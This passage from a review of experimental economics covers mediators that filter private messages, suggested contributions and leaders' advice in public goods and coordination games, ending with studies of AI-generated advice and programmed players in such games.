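The rule also has to make honesty worthwhile. A funder's own loss is the expected squared distance from the total that they want, and in the worked case it comes out as follows:

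| | Silence | Mediator, honest report | Mediator, false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 0.0049 | 0.0046 | 0.0057 |
| Neutral | 0.0049 | 0.0040 | 0.0044 |
| Favours B | 0.0049 | 0.0044 | 0.0048 |

In the false reports, the biased types claim to be neutral and the neutral type claims to be biased. Claiming the opposite bias changes nothing, because the mediator treats both biases alike. Every type does best by being honest and does better than in silence, so both funders would agree to consult the mediator. The gain from honesty is smallest for the funder who favours B, again because a small bias makes the random assignment less of a threat. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park prove that honesty is best for every type under this rule if *l* is at most about −0.59*h*, and that the rule is then the best of its kind. The smaller bias in the example is 0.07, which is above the required minimum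 of 0.059.

### How much the filter improves matters

Using the formulas in their paper, the totals going to area A in the worked case are:

| Funders' types | Chance | Silence | Mediator | Both types openly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour A | 1/9 | 1.19 | 1.178 | 1.10 |
| One favours A, one neutral | 2/9 | 1.09 | 1.078 | 1.00 |
| One favours A, one favours B | 2/9 | 1.02 | 1.008 or 1.023 | 1.00 |
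| Both neutral | 1/9 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One favours B, one neutral | 2/9 | 0.92 | 0.923 | 1.00 |
| Both favour B | 1/9 | 0.85 | 0.853 | 0.93 |
| Expected loss to society | | 0.0098 | 0.0087 | 0.0017 |

The mediator cuts the expected loss by 12%. If each funder had $1 million, the typical misallocation (the square root of the expected loss) would fall from about $99,000 to about $93,000. The last column shows the loss if both funders could see each other's types. They would then take on different areas unless they shared a bias, and the loss would fall by 83%. The mediator can't achieve most of that reduction, because funders need a reason to report truthfully, and it can only give them one by withholding most of what it learns.

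About four-fifths of the improvement comes from the cases in the first two rows, where at least one funder favours A and neither favours B. The case where both funders are neutral, the only one in which the mediator achieves a perfect split, contributes about 1%. The random assignment matters mainly because it deters biased funders from claiming to be neutral.

The percentage improvement depends on the relative size of the two biases, not their absolute size. When they are equal and opposite, the totals are the same with a mediator as in silence. The improvement is about 3.5% when the smaller bias is 90% of the larger, and it peaks at about 18% when the smaller is 59% of the larger, just before honesty breaks down.

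The mediator's main advantage over direct talk is that hiding one funder's type makes honest reporting more attractive. The mediator can therefore help in cases such as *l* = −0.07, where the red-and-blue lottery breaks down. Hiding the type hardly improves the allocation by itself, so wherever the lottery works, the mediator's extra benefit is at most about 0.2% of the loss. When *l* is −0.09, for example, the two funders could run the lottery themselves. The lottery and the mediator both reduce the loss from 0.0121 to 0.0116, and their results differ only in the sixth decimal place.

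### What the theorem takes for granted

The funders in this model cannot free-ride because each must spend a fixed budget entirely on the two areas and chooses only how to divide it. In the threshold and linear games, people can keep their money, so a mediator who obtained honest reports would still have to persuade them to contribute. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park draw this contrast between their model and the three-person games of Palfrey and Rosenthal.

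The result also relies on a chance that the funders are neutral. If each were certain to lean one way or the other, the mediator could ask only about the direction of the bias, and Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park note that mediation would then be useless. They prove their main result for three equally likely types and show that it still holds when those odds change modestly.

"Best rule" also has a restricted meaning, since they consider only public announcements that leave both funders with consistent beliefs and never disclose the direction of a bias. They think both restrictions are reasonable and suspect that other schemes would be too complex to use, but they do not prove that no other scheme would do better. Their finding about direct talk covers only a single round in which both funders speak at once. Aumann and Hart (2003) show in *Long Cheap Talk* that long conversations can achieve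 more than a single message in other two-player games, so the theorem does not settle what Ana and Ben might achieve by negotiating for longer.

The mediator must also stick to the announced rule. After hearing that both funders are biased, a well-meaning mediator might want to say more, and a partisan one might want to name whichever funder suited its own purposes. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park think this assumption fits a computerised information system. It fits a person with a stake in the outcome less well. Koessler and Skreta study an interested party who has private information, picks the communication scheme and cannot commit to it beforehand. Some schemes that would be best if chosen in advance then fail, because the party would sometimes do better by switching to another. Their model also assumes that the players cannot talk to each other outside the scheme, which is easier to ensure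 on a company's platform than among neighbours.

Whether any mediator can help depends on the game. This theorem gives a workable rule for funders who offset each other's spending. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* considers the reverse case, in which each player wants to do more when the others do more, as when competing firms follow each other's price rises. If the firms' private information is about their own costs, no rule can get them to share any of it. High-cost firms want to charge more, but they gain less than other firms when rivals charge more, so the treatment that would keep them honest conflicts with the advice they would follow.

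When the private information is about demand, a mediator can succeed if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Firms that report low demand are hurt by lower prices from their rivals, but in return the mediator sometimes tells them something about those rivals, since information is all it has to offer. Firms that report high demand benefit from higher prices but learn nothing. Even when the mediator succeeds, whenever sharing information could raise total profits, the firms earn less than they would if nobody had to be induced to tell the truth. The same shortfall separates 12% from 83% in the funders' case.

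### A proof that others cite as evidence

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park's paper presents a model, proofs and a discussion of how the result might apply to humanitarian aid, but no experiment. Yet Papamichalis and colleagues cite it in the literature review of their 2025 study of Honduran villages for the statement that a mediator "has been shown to improve coordination in public good provision by resolving strategic uncertainty".

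Readers could easily take that to mean somebody had tried it with real groups. The Honduran experiment did not test it, since its players could not communicate and had no mediator. The description of the mechanism is also misleading. The mediator in the theorem works by leaving each funder partly uninformed about the other, and it improves the division of money the funders were always going to spend. Neither the proof nor the Honduran experiment shows whether people would report honestly to such a mediator or understand an announcement that deliberately omits information.

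## Have message-filtering mediators worked in experiments?

Nobody seems to have tested the funders' mediator on real people, or any mediator that filters private messages in a public goods game. *Mediated Talk*, an encyclopedia entry by Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), describes experiments on giving advice, sensitive survey questions, whistleblowing and conflict, but none on public goods. It would not cover any test published since then.

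The closest evidence comes from two experiments with games other than public goods games, in which pairs of people dealt with each other through a computer that followed a published rule. In both, people were more honest with the computer than with each other. The extra honesty brought a modest gain in one experiment and no gain in the other.

### How losing messages can make honesty safe

The economist Roger Myerson illustrated the idea with a messenger pigeon that gets lost half the time. A sender with something to hide can choose not to send the pigeon, because the person waiting won't know whether it got lost or never left.

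Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Mediated Talk*, a draft paper with the same title as the later overview, turned this into an experiment. In each round a sender learned which of two equally likely situations, *s* or *t*, applied. A receiver who did not know the situation then chose Left, Centre or Right. The sender's points come first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation *s* | 110, 120 | 10, 0 | 60, 100 |
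| Situation *t* | 80, 0 | 10, 120 | 130, 90 |

A receiver who knows nothing should choose Right, which earns 95 on average, while Left and Centre each earn 60. If the sender could credibly reveal *s*, the receiver would choose Left, and both players would earn more than they would from Right. But if the receiver believed every message, a sender in *t* could claim *s* and earn 80 points from Left, instead of telling the truth and earning 10 from Centre. Every sender therefore claims *s*, and the receiver learns nothing.

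The mediator was a computer that passed on every report of *t* but changed half of the reports of *s* to *t*. If senders are honest, a receiver who hears *s* knows that it is true and chooses Left. A receiver who hears *t* does best by choosing Right, since there is only a one-in-three chance that the situation is really *s*. On average, a sender in *t* now earns 130 by reporting *t* and 105 by claiming *s*, while a sender in *s* earns 85 by reporting *s* and 60 by claiming *t*. Senders in *t* do better by telling the truth because the altered messages leave receivers unsure whether a report of *t* is true.

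The 456 participants were students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They played 60 rounds with randomly chosen partners, and everyone knew the rule. They talked directly in two treatments and through the mediator in three. The treatments also varied the wording, with some messages describing the situation and others recommending an action.

| | Direct talk, theory | Direct talk, observed | Mediator, theory | Mediator, observed |
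|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders in *t* who admitted it, first ten rounds | 0% | 39% | 100% | 79% |
| Same, last ten rounds | 0% | 12% | 100% | 75% |
| Receivers who chose Left when the situation was *s*, last ten rounds | 0% | 13% | 50% | 35% |
| Sender's average earnings, last ten rounds | 95 | 80.9 | 107.5 | 85.8 |
| Receiver's average earnings, last ten rounds | 95 | 85.6 | 100 | 90.4 |

The mediator clearly helped information get through. In the last ten rounds of direct talk, receivers chose Left correctly in 6% of rounds and wrongly in another 6%. With the mediator, they chose it correctly in 18% and wrongly in 4%. The two groups were much closer at the start, because many senders in *t* were honest even without a mediator. Those senders became less honest with experience, while senders using the mediator stayed honest.

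The gains in earnings were statistically significant but small. Senders gained less than half of what the theory predicted. Receivers gained almost as much as predicted, but they started from such a low base that they would still have earned more by ignoring every message and always choosing Right.

Many receivers seem to have misunderstood the filter. When they heard *t*, they chose Centre 23% of the time, which no belief about the sender can justify. Centre beats Right only if the receiver is at least 77% sure of *t*, and a receiver who hears *t* through the filter can't reasonably be more than 67% sure. Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of players treated the mediator's messages as if they came directly from the sender.

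These mistakes also hurt honest senders. Given how receivers behaved in the last ten rounds, a sender in *t* could expect about 101 points for admitting it and 97 for claiming *s*, so the reward for honesty fell from 25 points to about four.

In the 2019 draft, the wording of the messages made no difference. But in the published version, *Mediated talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2023), the mediator helped with several kinds of wording that fitted its rule and failed with one that did not.

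If the computer passed on every report of *s* and changed half of the reports of *t*, it would in theory work just as well, provided that senders said *t* when they meant *s* and *s* when they meant *t*. But people start from the ordinary meaning of words, and a sender in *t* who reported *t* would be exposed half the time. Several standard criteria for choosing between equilibria, such as picking the one with the highest payoffs, wrongly predicted what players would do when the ordinary meanings didn't fit the filter. A designer therefore cannot rely on people to discover an unnatural code, even when it would benefit them.

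Blume and colleagues' overview covers two other settings in which filtering made people more truthful. In one, a random device decided which question a person answered, so a "yes" did not prove they had an embarrassing trait. People told the truth more often than when asked directly, but not always, which makes it hard to estimate how common the trait is. In the other, Chassang and Zehnder's whistleblowing experiment, a mediator improved the flow of information.

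### Admitting weakness to a mediator

In the Hong Kong experiment, only one player had a secret, and the mediator just passed on messages. The mediator had a harder job in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), because both players had secrets and the mediator had to propose a settlement that either could reject.

The two players had 100 points to divide. Each was either strong or weak and knew only their own strength. If they failed to agree, they fought, and only 70 points were left. A strong player facing a weak one got all 70, while equally matched players got 35 each. Each player's chance of being strong was one-half in half of the sessions and one-third in the others.

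In the direct treatment, players told each other that they were strong or weak, or stayed silent. Each then demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out, and they fought if either walked out or the demands came to more than 100. In the mediated treatment, they reported privately to a computer, which either recommended a split or refused to mediate, in which case they fought. The computer used the rule that gives the best chance of peace in a 2015 model by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, and the rule stayed on display throughout:

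| What the players report | Strong players are one-half of the population | Strong players are one-third of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70–30 five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 | 70–30 three times in four, otherwise refuse |
| Both strong | 50–50 half the time, otherwise refuse | Always refuse |
| Chance of peace if everyone is honest and accepts | 87.5% | 78% |

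Refusing to mediate discourages weak players from claiming to be strong, since a weak player who fights a strong one gets nothing. Cancelling the project served the same purpose in the earlier example of a public good with private costs.

The rule for the one-half sessions also hides information. A strong player would rather fight a weak opponent for 70 points than accept 50, but when offered 50–50 cannot tell whether the opponent is strong or weak. If everyone is honest, the chance that the opponent is strong is 4/7, so fighting earns an average of 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 points, the same as accepting. The one-third rule hides nothing from an honest strong player, who is only ever offered 70.

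The 144 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, played 20 rounds of each treatment with changing partners. In a further treatment, other participants played the mediator.

| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-half strong: weak players who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| One-half strong: pairs that made peace | 57% | 50% | 55% |
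| One-third strong: weak players who admitted it | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| One-third strong: pairs that made peace | 49% | 40% | 46% |

The computer roughly doubled the share of weak players who told the truth. Strong players were mostly honest in every treatment. Yet pairs did not make peace more often when they communicated through the computer than when they talked directly, and their peace rate with the computer was more than 30 percentage points below what the theory allows.

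### Why honesty did not bring peace

Many weak players still claimed to be strong, so the computer refused more often than it would have with honest players. In the one-half sessions, strong players who had reported honestly also rejected more than a third of the 50–50 offers they received.

These rejections made sense. Under the rule, a strong player is indifferent between accepting 50 and fighting only if everybody tells the truth. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, a strong player who gets a 50–50 offer is slightly more likely to face a weak opponent. Fighting then earns slightly more than 50, so every strong player should reject every such offer. The chance of peace drops straight from 87.5% to about 56%, even if almost everybody is honest.

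Honesty also doesn't guarantee the best outcome, because there are other equilibria. If strong players expect each other to reject a 50–50 split, accepting it makes a difference only against weak opponents, whom they would rather fight. Casella and colleagues found that equilibria under the same rule range from almost no peace to a great deal of it.

Strong players accepted just under 60% of 50–50 offers, although in theory they should have accepted none once some people were lying. Casella and colleagues found little evidence that strong players were avoiding risk. They think it more likely that the wrong choice reduced payoffs too little to matter. In an earlier draft by the same team, about 93% of strong players and 64% of weak ones lost less than 5% of the maximum payoff by failing to choose the best response to how others played. The players' choices were far from random, since random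 play would have left at most a fifth of weak players with losses that small.

A choice that lost a player only a few points could still lose the pair many more, because each fight destroyed 30 points. In the one-third sessions, a strong player who pretended to be weak and rejected whatever the computer offered would get 70 points against a weak opponent and 35 against a strong one, the same as by being honest. The weak opponent bore the entire loss from the fight.

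A mediation rule that tolerates some lying might work better than one that is optimal in theory. In the one-half case, Casella and colleagues calculate that a mediator that hid nothing could achieve 80% peace. It would recommend 70–30 whenever one player claimed to be strong and the other weak. When both claimed to be strong, it would recommend 50–50 one time in five. A strong player offered 50–50 should accept as long as at least 57% of such opponents really are strong and they accept too, so a few lies would not make the scheme fail. Nobody tested this version, though, and hiding nothing was not enough to bring peace in the one-third sessions.

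### Human mediators

The participants who played the mediator had no published rule to follow. They earned 60 points if both players accepted their proposal, 20 if either rejected it, and 40 for refusing to mediate. Pairs with a human mediator made peace about eight percentage points less often than pairs that talked directly, after adjusting for other differences between the rounds.

The human mediators were too lenient in some cases and too harsh in others. When both players in the one-third sessions claimed to be strong, the mediator proposed a split about half the time, although the computer always refused. When both admitted to being weak, the mediator refused 21% of the time, although an even split would have suited everyone. A weak player therefore had less to fear from claiming to be strong and less to gain from admitting weakness. The mediators were students new to the task, and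 they changed every round, so they could not build a reputation for sticking to a policy, as a professional might.

*When Does Mediation Work?* (Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux), a conference abstract, reports preliminary results on human mediators who recommended a settlement but did not filter messages. Two people bargained after a task in which it was unclear whether the better performer had worked harder or been luckier. Mediation did not reliably make agreements more frequent, faster or fairer. People who trusted the mediator did better on all three measures, but the abstract does not describe any attempt to vary trust, so the difference may arise because trusting people are easier to bargain with.

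### Would a filter help to fund a public good?

Like the players in these experiments, members of a public goods group often have private information and a reason to misreport it. The evidence on how honestly they talk without a mediator is fairly encouraging. *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods* (Cox, De Geest and colleagues, 2026) measured their honesty in the game with private clues, where the return on contributions is either high or low. A selfish member with an unfavourable clue should report a favourable one so that the others contribute more. If the others follow the majority of reported clues, the liar gains 33% of a member's endowment in a group of three, 43% in a group of seven and 24% in a group of 21.

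Even so, members with unfavourable clues reported them truthfully 79%, 75% and 75% of the time, far more often than senders in *t* or weak players did when talking directly. Garbling such reports would mostly destroy accurate information. The case for a filter is stronger when lying is more profitable. In *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, Cox and Stoddard (2018) increased the incentive to exaggerate by making the clues less accurate or by narrowing the gap between the two returns. Both changes increased misreporting and left little benefit from talking.

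But a filter would have trouble making selfish members honest in this game, because they all want the others to contribute, whatever their own clue. A mediator could reward an honest report with better advice about the member's own contribution, but that advice is worth little. In Cox and colleagues' game, a member with an unfavourable clue knows there is a 30% chance of the high return, in which case each token contributed gives the contributor back 1.2 tokens. Knowing the return for certain would therefore add at most 0.3 × 0.2, or 6% of the endowment, to the member's expected earnings. To keep selfish members honest, the mediator would have to limit each report's influence on the others until exaggerating gained no more than that.

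A threshold game may suit a mediator better than the conflict game, where strong players rejected 50–50 offers because the right answer depended on what their opponent was hiding. In the earlier example with costs of 2 or 8 and a good worth 10, each of the two people the mediator names as payers only has to expect the other to pay. If someone has lied about their cost, the mediator may choose the higher-cost payer, but neither payer has a reason to refuse. A mediator may still add little, since the groups that chatted freely in Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy's experiment already did as well as any mediator could in theory. Casella and colleagues also cite a result by Fey and Ramsay on a similar conflict model, in which a mediator cannot improve on direct talk if each side's secret is its own cost of fighting and not its strength.

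The funders in Halonen-Akatwijuka and Park's model are more like the players in these experiments, because each funder's best choice depends on the other's hidden preference. With the mediator in their worked example, a funder who favours area B does only slightly better by being honest than by lying. Real funders might overlook such a small difference, as many of Casella and colleagues' players seem to have done. They would also have to interpret an announcement that deliberately leaves something out, and about a fifth of the players in Hong Kong apparently failed to do this.

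Misunderstandings like these could do more harm in a larger group. If each of five members has an independent 80% chance of understanding the mediator, all five will understand it only about a third of the time, which is a serious problem when the good needs everyone's payment. Both experiments tested only pairs, and neither used a game in which people could keep their money and still enjoy what others had paid for.

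Neither experiment kept the same partners together. A village committee or a pair of aid agencies may work together for years, which would give members a reason to protect a reputation for honesty but would also make secrets harder to keep. Casella and colleagues' players always learned their opponent's strength after a fight, and in a lasting relationship a mediator could not hide that strength again in the next round.

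## Do people follow contributions recommended by a leader or outsider?

A third party can help by announcing how much each member should contribute, without collecting any private information. A charity does this when it prints a suggested amount on a donation form. Members don't have to report or decode anything, but each still has to decide whether to follow the advice and judge whether the others will.

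### Instructions from the experimenter

Experimenters call a public, non-binding instruction of this kind an *assignment*. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio first tested assignments in 1992. Their standard was strict equilibrium, which requires each player's assigned choice to be the only best one for them if everyone else obeys. According to Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, Van Huyck and his colleagues gave pairs a game with three equilibria, ranked from best to worst for both players, and 98% of pairs played the best one when told to.

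That was an easy test because the best equilibrium also required the least trust. Bangun, Chaudhuri and colleagues ran a harder test in *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* (2006), using a stag hunt in which the better outcome was riskier. Most subjects failed to reach the better outcome without an assignment, but more than 90% of pairs reached it with one.

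Larger groups are harder to persuade. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit ran a version of the minimum-effort game with 210 students in Auckland. Each player chose a number from 1.1 to 1.7 and earned the lowest number chosen in the group minus half their own. Choosing the highest number was worth the risk at the same odds of everyone else choosing it as in the classic version.

The experimenters gave every player a written instruction to choose the highest number, and in some sessions an assistant also read it aloud. Groups that stayed together overcame their coordination failure when the instruction was read aloud as well. Hearing it read assured players that the others had received the same instruction, but told them nothing new about the game. This suggests that assignments work by changing what people expect of each other. Groups with new members every round did not coordinate even when it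 was read aloud, and succeeded only when the experimenters paid a bonus for good performance.

In a linear public goods game, an assignment to give everything is not an equilibrium for selfish players. *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (Seely, Van Huyck and Battalio, 2005) tested assignments in a modified version of the linear game and counted an assignment as credible only if participants followed it. Groups of four rarely followed an assignment to the symmetric efficient outcome, in which all members make the same choice and the group earns as much as possible. The paper found one assignment that participants followed, in the last match of a repeated game. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe the same experiment more favourably, as evidence that assignments raise contributions and reduce free-riding. Both descriptions can be true, since an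 assignment that few people follow in full may still raise contributions.

### Why an equal split is a weak recommendation

The threshold game should be better suited to recommendations, because an equal split of the cost is a strict equilibrium. In Alberti and Cartwright's game, for example, if four members each contribute 25 tokens, the fifth gains 25 by contributing the same and nothing by contributing less.

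In *The Effect of Recommended Contributions in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Croson and Marks (2001) found that recommendations made little difference when all group members valued the good equally, but raised the success rate from 48% to 57% when members valued it differently. Alberti and Cartwright point out that this only brought these groups level with the groups whose members valued the good equally, and that no recommendation lifted success above 60%. In the earlier *Using suggested contributions in fundraising for public good*, Marks, Schansberg and Croson (1999) also found suggestions ineffective among people who valued the good equally.

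One explanation is that people with equal values can already see that an equal split is the natural choice, so a recommendation adds no information. People with unequal values have several reasonable ways to share the cost, and a recommendation at least identifies one of them.

Groups still failed about four times in ten, partly because small individual chances of falling short add up across a group. If five people must all pay their full share, and each does so independently 89% of the time, the group succeeds only about 56% of the time. Alberti and Cartwright also point out that members gain when somebody else pays more than an equal share, so anyone who expects this has a reason to pay a little less. In a stag hunt where both players aim for the best outcome, neither can gain from the other's mistake in this way.

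| Game and recommendation | Is following it best if everyone else does? | Would anyone prefer another equilibrium? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt in pairs, choose the better outcome | Yes | No | Over 90% of pairs reached it |
| Minimum-effort game, fixed groups, choose the highest number | Yes | No | Coordinated if they heard it read aloud |
| Minimum-effort game, new groups each round | Yes | No | Did not coordinate without a bonus |
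| Threshold game, split the cost equally | Yes | Yes | No effect with equal values, 48% to 57% success with unequal values |
| Modified linear game, everyone makes the efficient contribution | Not for selfish players in the standard version | | Groups of four rarely followed it |

The pattern fits the idea that people follow advice when following it is an equilibrium and nobody would prefer a different equilibrium. But these experiments used different payoffs, group sizes and wording, so the comparison between rows is only suggestive.

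### When one member writes to the others

An experimenter who gives participants instructions has nothing at stake. In *Leading by Words*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009) had a group member give them instead, with much better results in a linear public goods game.

Groups of four in Jena played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each member received 25 units a round, and every unit contributed returned 0.4 to each member, so each earned 40 if everybody gave everything and 25 if nobody gave. In two treatments, the computer picked one member at random and let that member send text messages to the other three, who could not reply. Messages were allowed before every round in one treatment and only before the first round in the other. A third treatment had no messages. Each treatment had 18 groups.

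Without messages, average contributions started at 57% of the maximum and ended at 19%. With a single message before the first round, they started at 90% and were still at 83% in the ninth round. Ten of the 18 groups contributed the maximum in each of the first nine rounds. Sending a message before every round worked no better than sending one at the start.

Three of the four members in these groups could not promise anything, although psychologists and economists had generally attributed the effect of talk to an exchange of promises. Even the writers seldom made promises, and only two of the opening messages contained one. Most of these messages proposed a specific contribution and stressed that everybody should stick to it, and many included a calculation of what each member would earn.

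Conditional cooperators want to match what the others give, so a message that names an amount can coordinate them as an assignment does in a stag hunt. This could explain these results, which seem to contradict the idea that advice must be an equilibrium for people to follow it. Koukoumelis and colleagues suggest this explanation and one other, that the message activates a norm of cooperation that people already hold.

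A one-shot version of the game, with 32 people in each treatment, removed any incentive to build a reputation. The message raised the average contribution from 6.9 units to 14.6. Many people still gave either nothing or nearly everything, so the message persuaded some but not others.

Contributions were highest after messages that named the full amount, urged everyone to conform and spelled out the payoffs. But writers chose their own words, as in the chat logs discussed earlier, so this evidence cannot show which sentences raised contributions. The random choice of who could write does show that having a writer raised them.

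### Leaders who say one thing and do another

A suggestion from a leader can also limit what people give. Levy, Padgitt and colleagues (2011), in *Leadership, cheap talk and really cheap talk*, studied a public goods game in which a leader, elected or picked at random, suggested a contribution. Members responded to suggestions from both kinds of leader, but treated them as an upper bound. A leader who suggests half of what members could give may therefore get less than half, and may also discourage those who would have given more.

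Members also watch what the leader does. In one of the Jena groups, the writer gave less in the first round than they had asked of the others. The group recovered and gave everything for three rounds, but contributions collapsed after the writer tried to free-ride again. In *Raising the price of talk*, Houser, Levy and colleagues (2014) varied how easily members could see their leader's contribution. Suggestions encouraged cooperation in every treatment. When the leader's behaviour was easy to see, both leaders and members were more likely to follow the suggestion, groups earned more, and contributions varied less. Visibility probably helps because it gives leaders a reason to follow their own advice and members a reason to believe that they will.

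Leaders can do much less when one person's low effort lowers the whole group's payoff. *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2015) tested leaders in a minimum-effort game in which effort was expensive compared with the gain from coordinating. Some leaders could only suggest an effort level, while others chose first and let the group see their choice. With either kind of leader, only about 30% to 40% of groups avoided falling to the lowest effort level. Groups already at that level did not recover in the long run.

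Dong and colleagues asked followers how they would respond to every possible suggestion or choice by the leader. A sizeable minority would always choose the lowest effort. With even one such person in a group, the best reply for everybody else, including the leader, is the lowest effort. Leaders would have earned no more by suggesting or choosing higher effort. One such person does far less damage in the Jena game. If one member gives nothing and the other three give everything, those three still earn 30 each, more than the 25 they would earn if nobody gave.

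### Advice from people who have played before

Peers can also advise people they will never play with. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe an experiment by Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher in which groups of eight played the minimum-effort game for ten rounds and then left written advice for the next group. Advisers also earned whatever their successors earned, which gave them a reason to be helpful. Over several generations, the advice led groups to the best outcome, but only if every member saw all of it and heard it read aloud. In a linear public goods experiment by Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra, the effect of advice also depended on reading it aloud.

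People may follow a recommendation more readily simply because it comes from a peer. In an earlier experiment that Koessler and colleagues cite, advice helped only when it came from a peer, and the experimenter's assignments have worked poorly in linear games. Koukoumelis and colleagues suggest that a message from inside the group persuades because the writer shares the group's fate, but their experiment had no outside writer for comparison.

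### How a leader loses credibility

Advice that turns out badly makes people less likely to follow the next recommendation. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) studied this in a coordination game about investment. Each group had five investors and an adviser who stayed together for 20 rounds. An investor could keep 7 tokens, gaining nothing from others' investments, or invest them. Investing paid one token for each member who invested, plus a bonus for the quality of the project, which was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5. Only the adviser received an estimate of the quality, and then recommended whether to invest.

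The adviser's interests differed from the investors'. At any quality above 0, the adviser earned 10 tokens if all five invested and 2 otherwise. If all five invested at quality 1, each investor got 6 tokens, a loss of one, and at quality 2 they only broke even. An adviser could recommend investing whenever the adviser would gain, or only when the investors would gain too.

A simplified calculation, in which the adviser knows the quality exactly, shows what an adviser gains by recommending investment less often. If the adviser recommends investing at every quality from 1 to 5, the average quality behind a recommendation is 3, and a follower earns more than 7 on average only if each of the other investors is more than 75% likely to follow. If the adviser recommends investing only at quality 3 or above, the average rises to 4 and the threshold falls to 50%. Recommending investment less often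 therefore persuades people who doubt that others will follow, as well as people who doubt the adviser. Cooper and colleagues call a leader's ability to convince followers that others will follow too *social credibility*.

In the experiment, advisers usually did not recommend investment when it was certain to hurt investors, and often did not when investors could gain only if most of them joined in. Investors were more likely to follow advisers who recommended investment less often. Advisers had less influence after a recommendation lost money, whether because the project was poor or because too few people had followed, so they could lose credibility even after giving sound advice.

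To measure the value of advisers' restraint, the researchers replaced some advisers with a program that recommended investment whenever it would benefit the adviser. Investors knew that the program followed a fixed rule but not what the rule was. They earned significantly less than investors with human advisers. In 41% of rounds, some invested while others did not, compared with 22% to 34% in the other treatments. The program's payoffs were no higher than a human adviser's, because its loss of credibility cancelled out the gain from recommending investment more often.

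In a final stage, advisers moved to new groups of investors who could see their record. Investors were less likely to follow an adviser who had given more bad advice to the previous group, even after the researchers controlled for what had happened in the new group. Advisers also had influence without private information. Investors who received the same estimate of quality as the adviser still responded strongly to the recommendation, evidently because they could infer from it what the others were likely to do.

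### Steering people with vague announcements

A leader who wants to steer people without lying can be vague. *Language and Government Coordination* (Agranov and Schotter, 2013) models a government that knows the state of the economy and wants to maximize its citizens' total earnings. The leader sees the state as a number between 0.2 and 6.2, and two followers each choose A or B. In one of the paper's two games, followers who know the number both choose B when it is below 3 and A when it is above 3, but they would earn the most in total by choosing A only when it is above 5.

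When the number is between 3 and 5, the leader therefore does better by hiding its exact value. The leader can truthfully announce only that it lies between 0.2 and 5. The followers infer an average of 2.6, which is below 3, so both choose B. This raises total earnings, but not everyone gains. If the number is 4, one follower earns 15.75 instead of 11, while the other earns 4 instead of 7. A leader who often did this to the same person might lose that person's trust, even without saying anything false.

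People playing the leader could announce any number, true or false. More than 80% used a strategy that hid the awkward range, about 10% told the truth, and followers tended to believe the announcements. Hiding the awkward range increased total earnings only in the second game, where the range was small. Where it was large, honest leaders did about as well.

The researchers also compared ways of wording announcements, using a computer that made only truthful ones. Two words, such as "low" and "high", worked about as well as numerical ranges, although followers had to learn which numbers each word covered. Using four words instead of two confused them. This gives fundraisers a reason to name a sum rather than ask for a "generous" gift, although Cooper and colleagues cite work by Serra-Garcia and co-authors in which vague language may have raised contributions in public goods games.

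### The same suggestion from a computer

Levy and colleagues tested whether the source of a suggested contribution matters by having a computer make suggestions identical to those of the human leaders. Members' contributions did not respond to the computer's suggestions. In the University of Richmond's *Will Robots Replace Leaders* (2018), Sandra Peart, one of the researchers, explains that followers knew whether a message came from a person or a machine. Since the wording was the same, a leader's suggestion must do more than give everyone the same number to think of. People must also read something into it, such as the leader's own intentions or disapproval of anyone who ignores it.

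That experiment predates language models, which can both recommend a contribution and argue for it. In *Chatbot or Humanaut*, Babin and Chauhan (2026) compared human and AI-generated advice in games that people played once. Human advice raised contributions to a public good by 19% and the likelihood of choosing the better option in a stag hunt by 14%, and cooperation was more common with human advice than with AI advice. In a 2024 draft of the paper, players also preferred human advice and were more willing to pay for it.

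The human advice was also more specific and appealed more to norms, whereas the AI advice explained the reasoning and emphasised risk and strategy. Babin and Chauhan's result could come partly from these differences. Levy and colleagues kept the words the same, so their result is clearer evidence that the source matters.

People seem to react less strongly to software that plays in the game. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups in a public goods game included a programmed player that the researchers labelled either human or AI. Average contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40 over ten rounds under both labels. Groups with the human label gave only a few tokens more.

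A program that explains the problem without recommending how much to contribute has also had little lasting effect. In *The Effect of Agent-Based Feedback on Prosociality in Social Dilemmas* (Renoux, Correia and colleagues, 2025), 265 people played a 15-round game in which five farmers paid into a fund to control a spreading pest. A cartoon robot gave feedback modelled on the first two elements that Koessler and colleagues had identified in human conversations. Reminders about the shared problem raised contributions only briefly, and feedback on the consequences of different strategies made people slightly more selfish.

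Participants believed the other four farmers were human, but they were programs that paid about three of their five coins each round. Because the programs kept paying, a player who learned more about the payoffs could discover that free-riding was safe. The experiment therefore shows how one person reacts to such feedback, but not whether it helps a real group coordinate.

### A persuasive adviser for every player

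*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest experiments on AI assistants in games of this kind. It recruited 1,283 people to play five rounds of a threshold game in real groups of five. Each player received ten tokens a round, and the group needed to contribute 30 in total, or six per player. If the group fell short, there was an 80% chance that a flood would wipe out everything the players had kept that round.

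Everyone giving six is an equilibrium, and so is everyone giving nothing. If the other four players each give six, a player who also gives six keeps four tokens, while one who gives nothing has a 20% chance of keeping ten, which is worth two on average.

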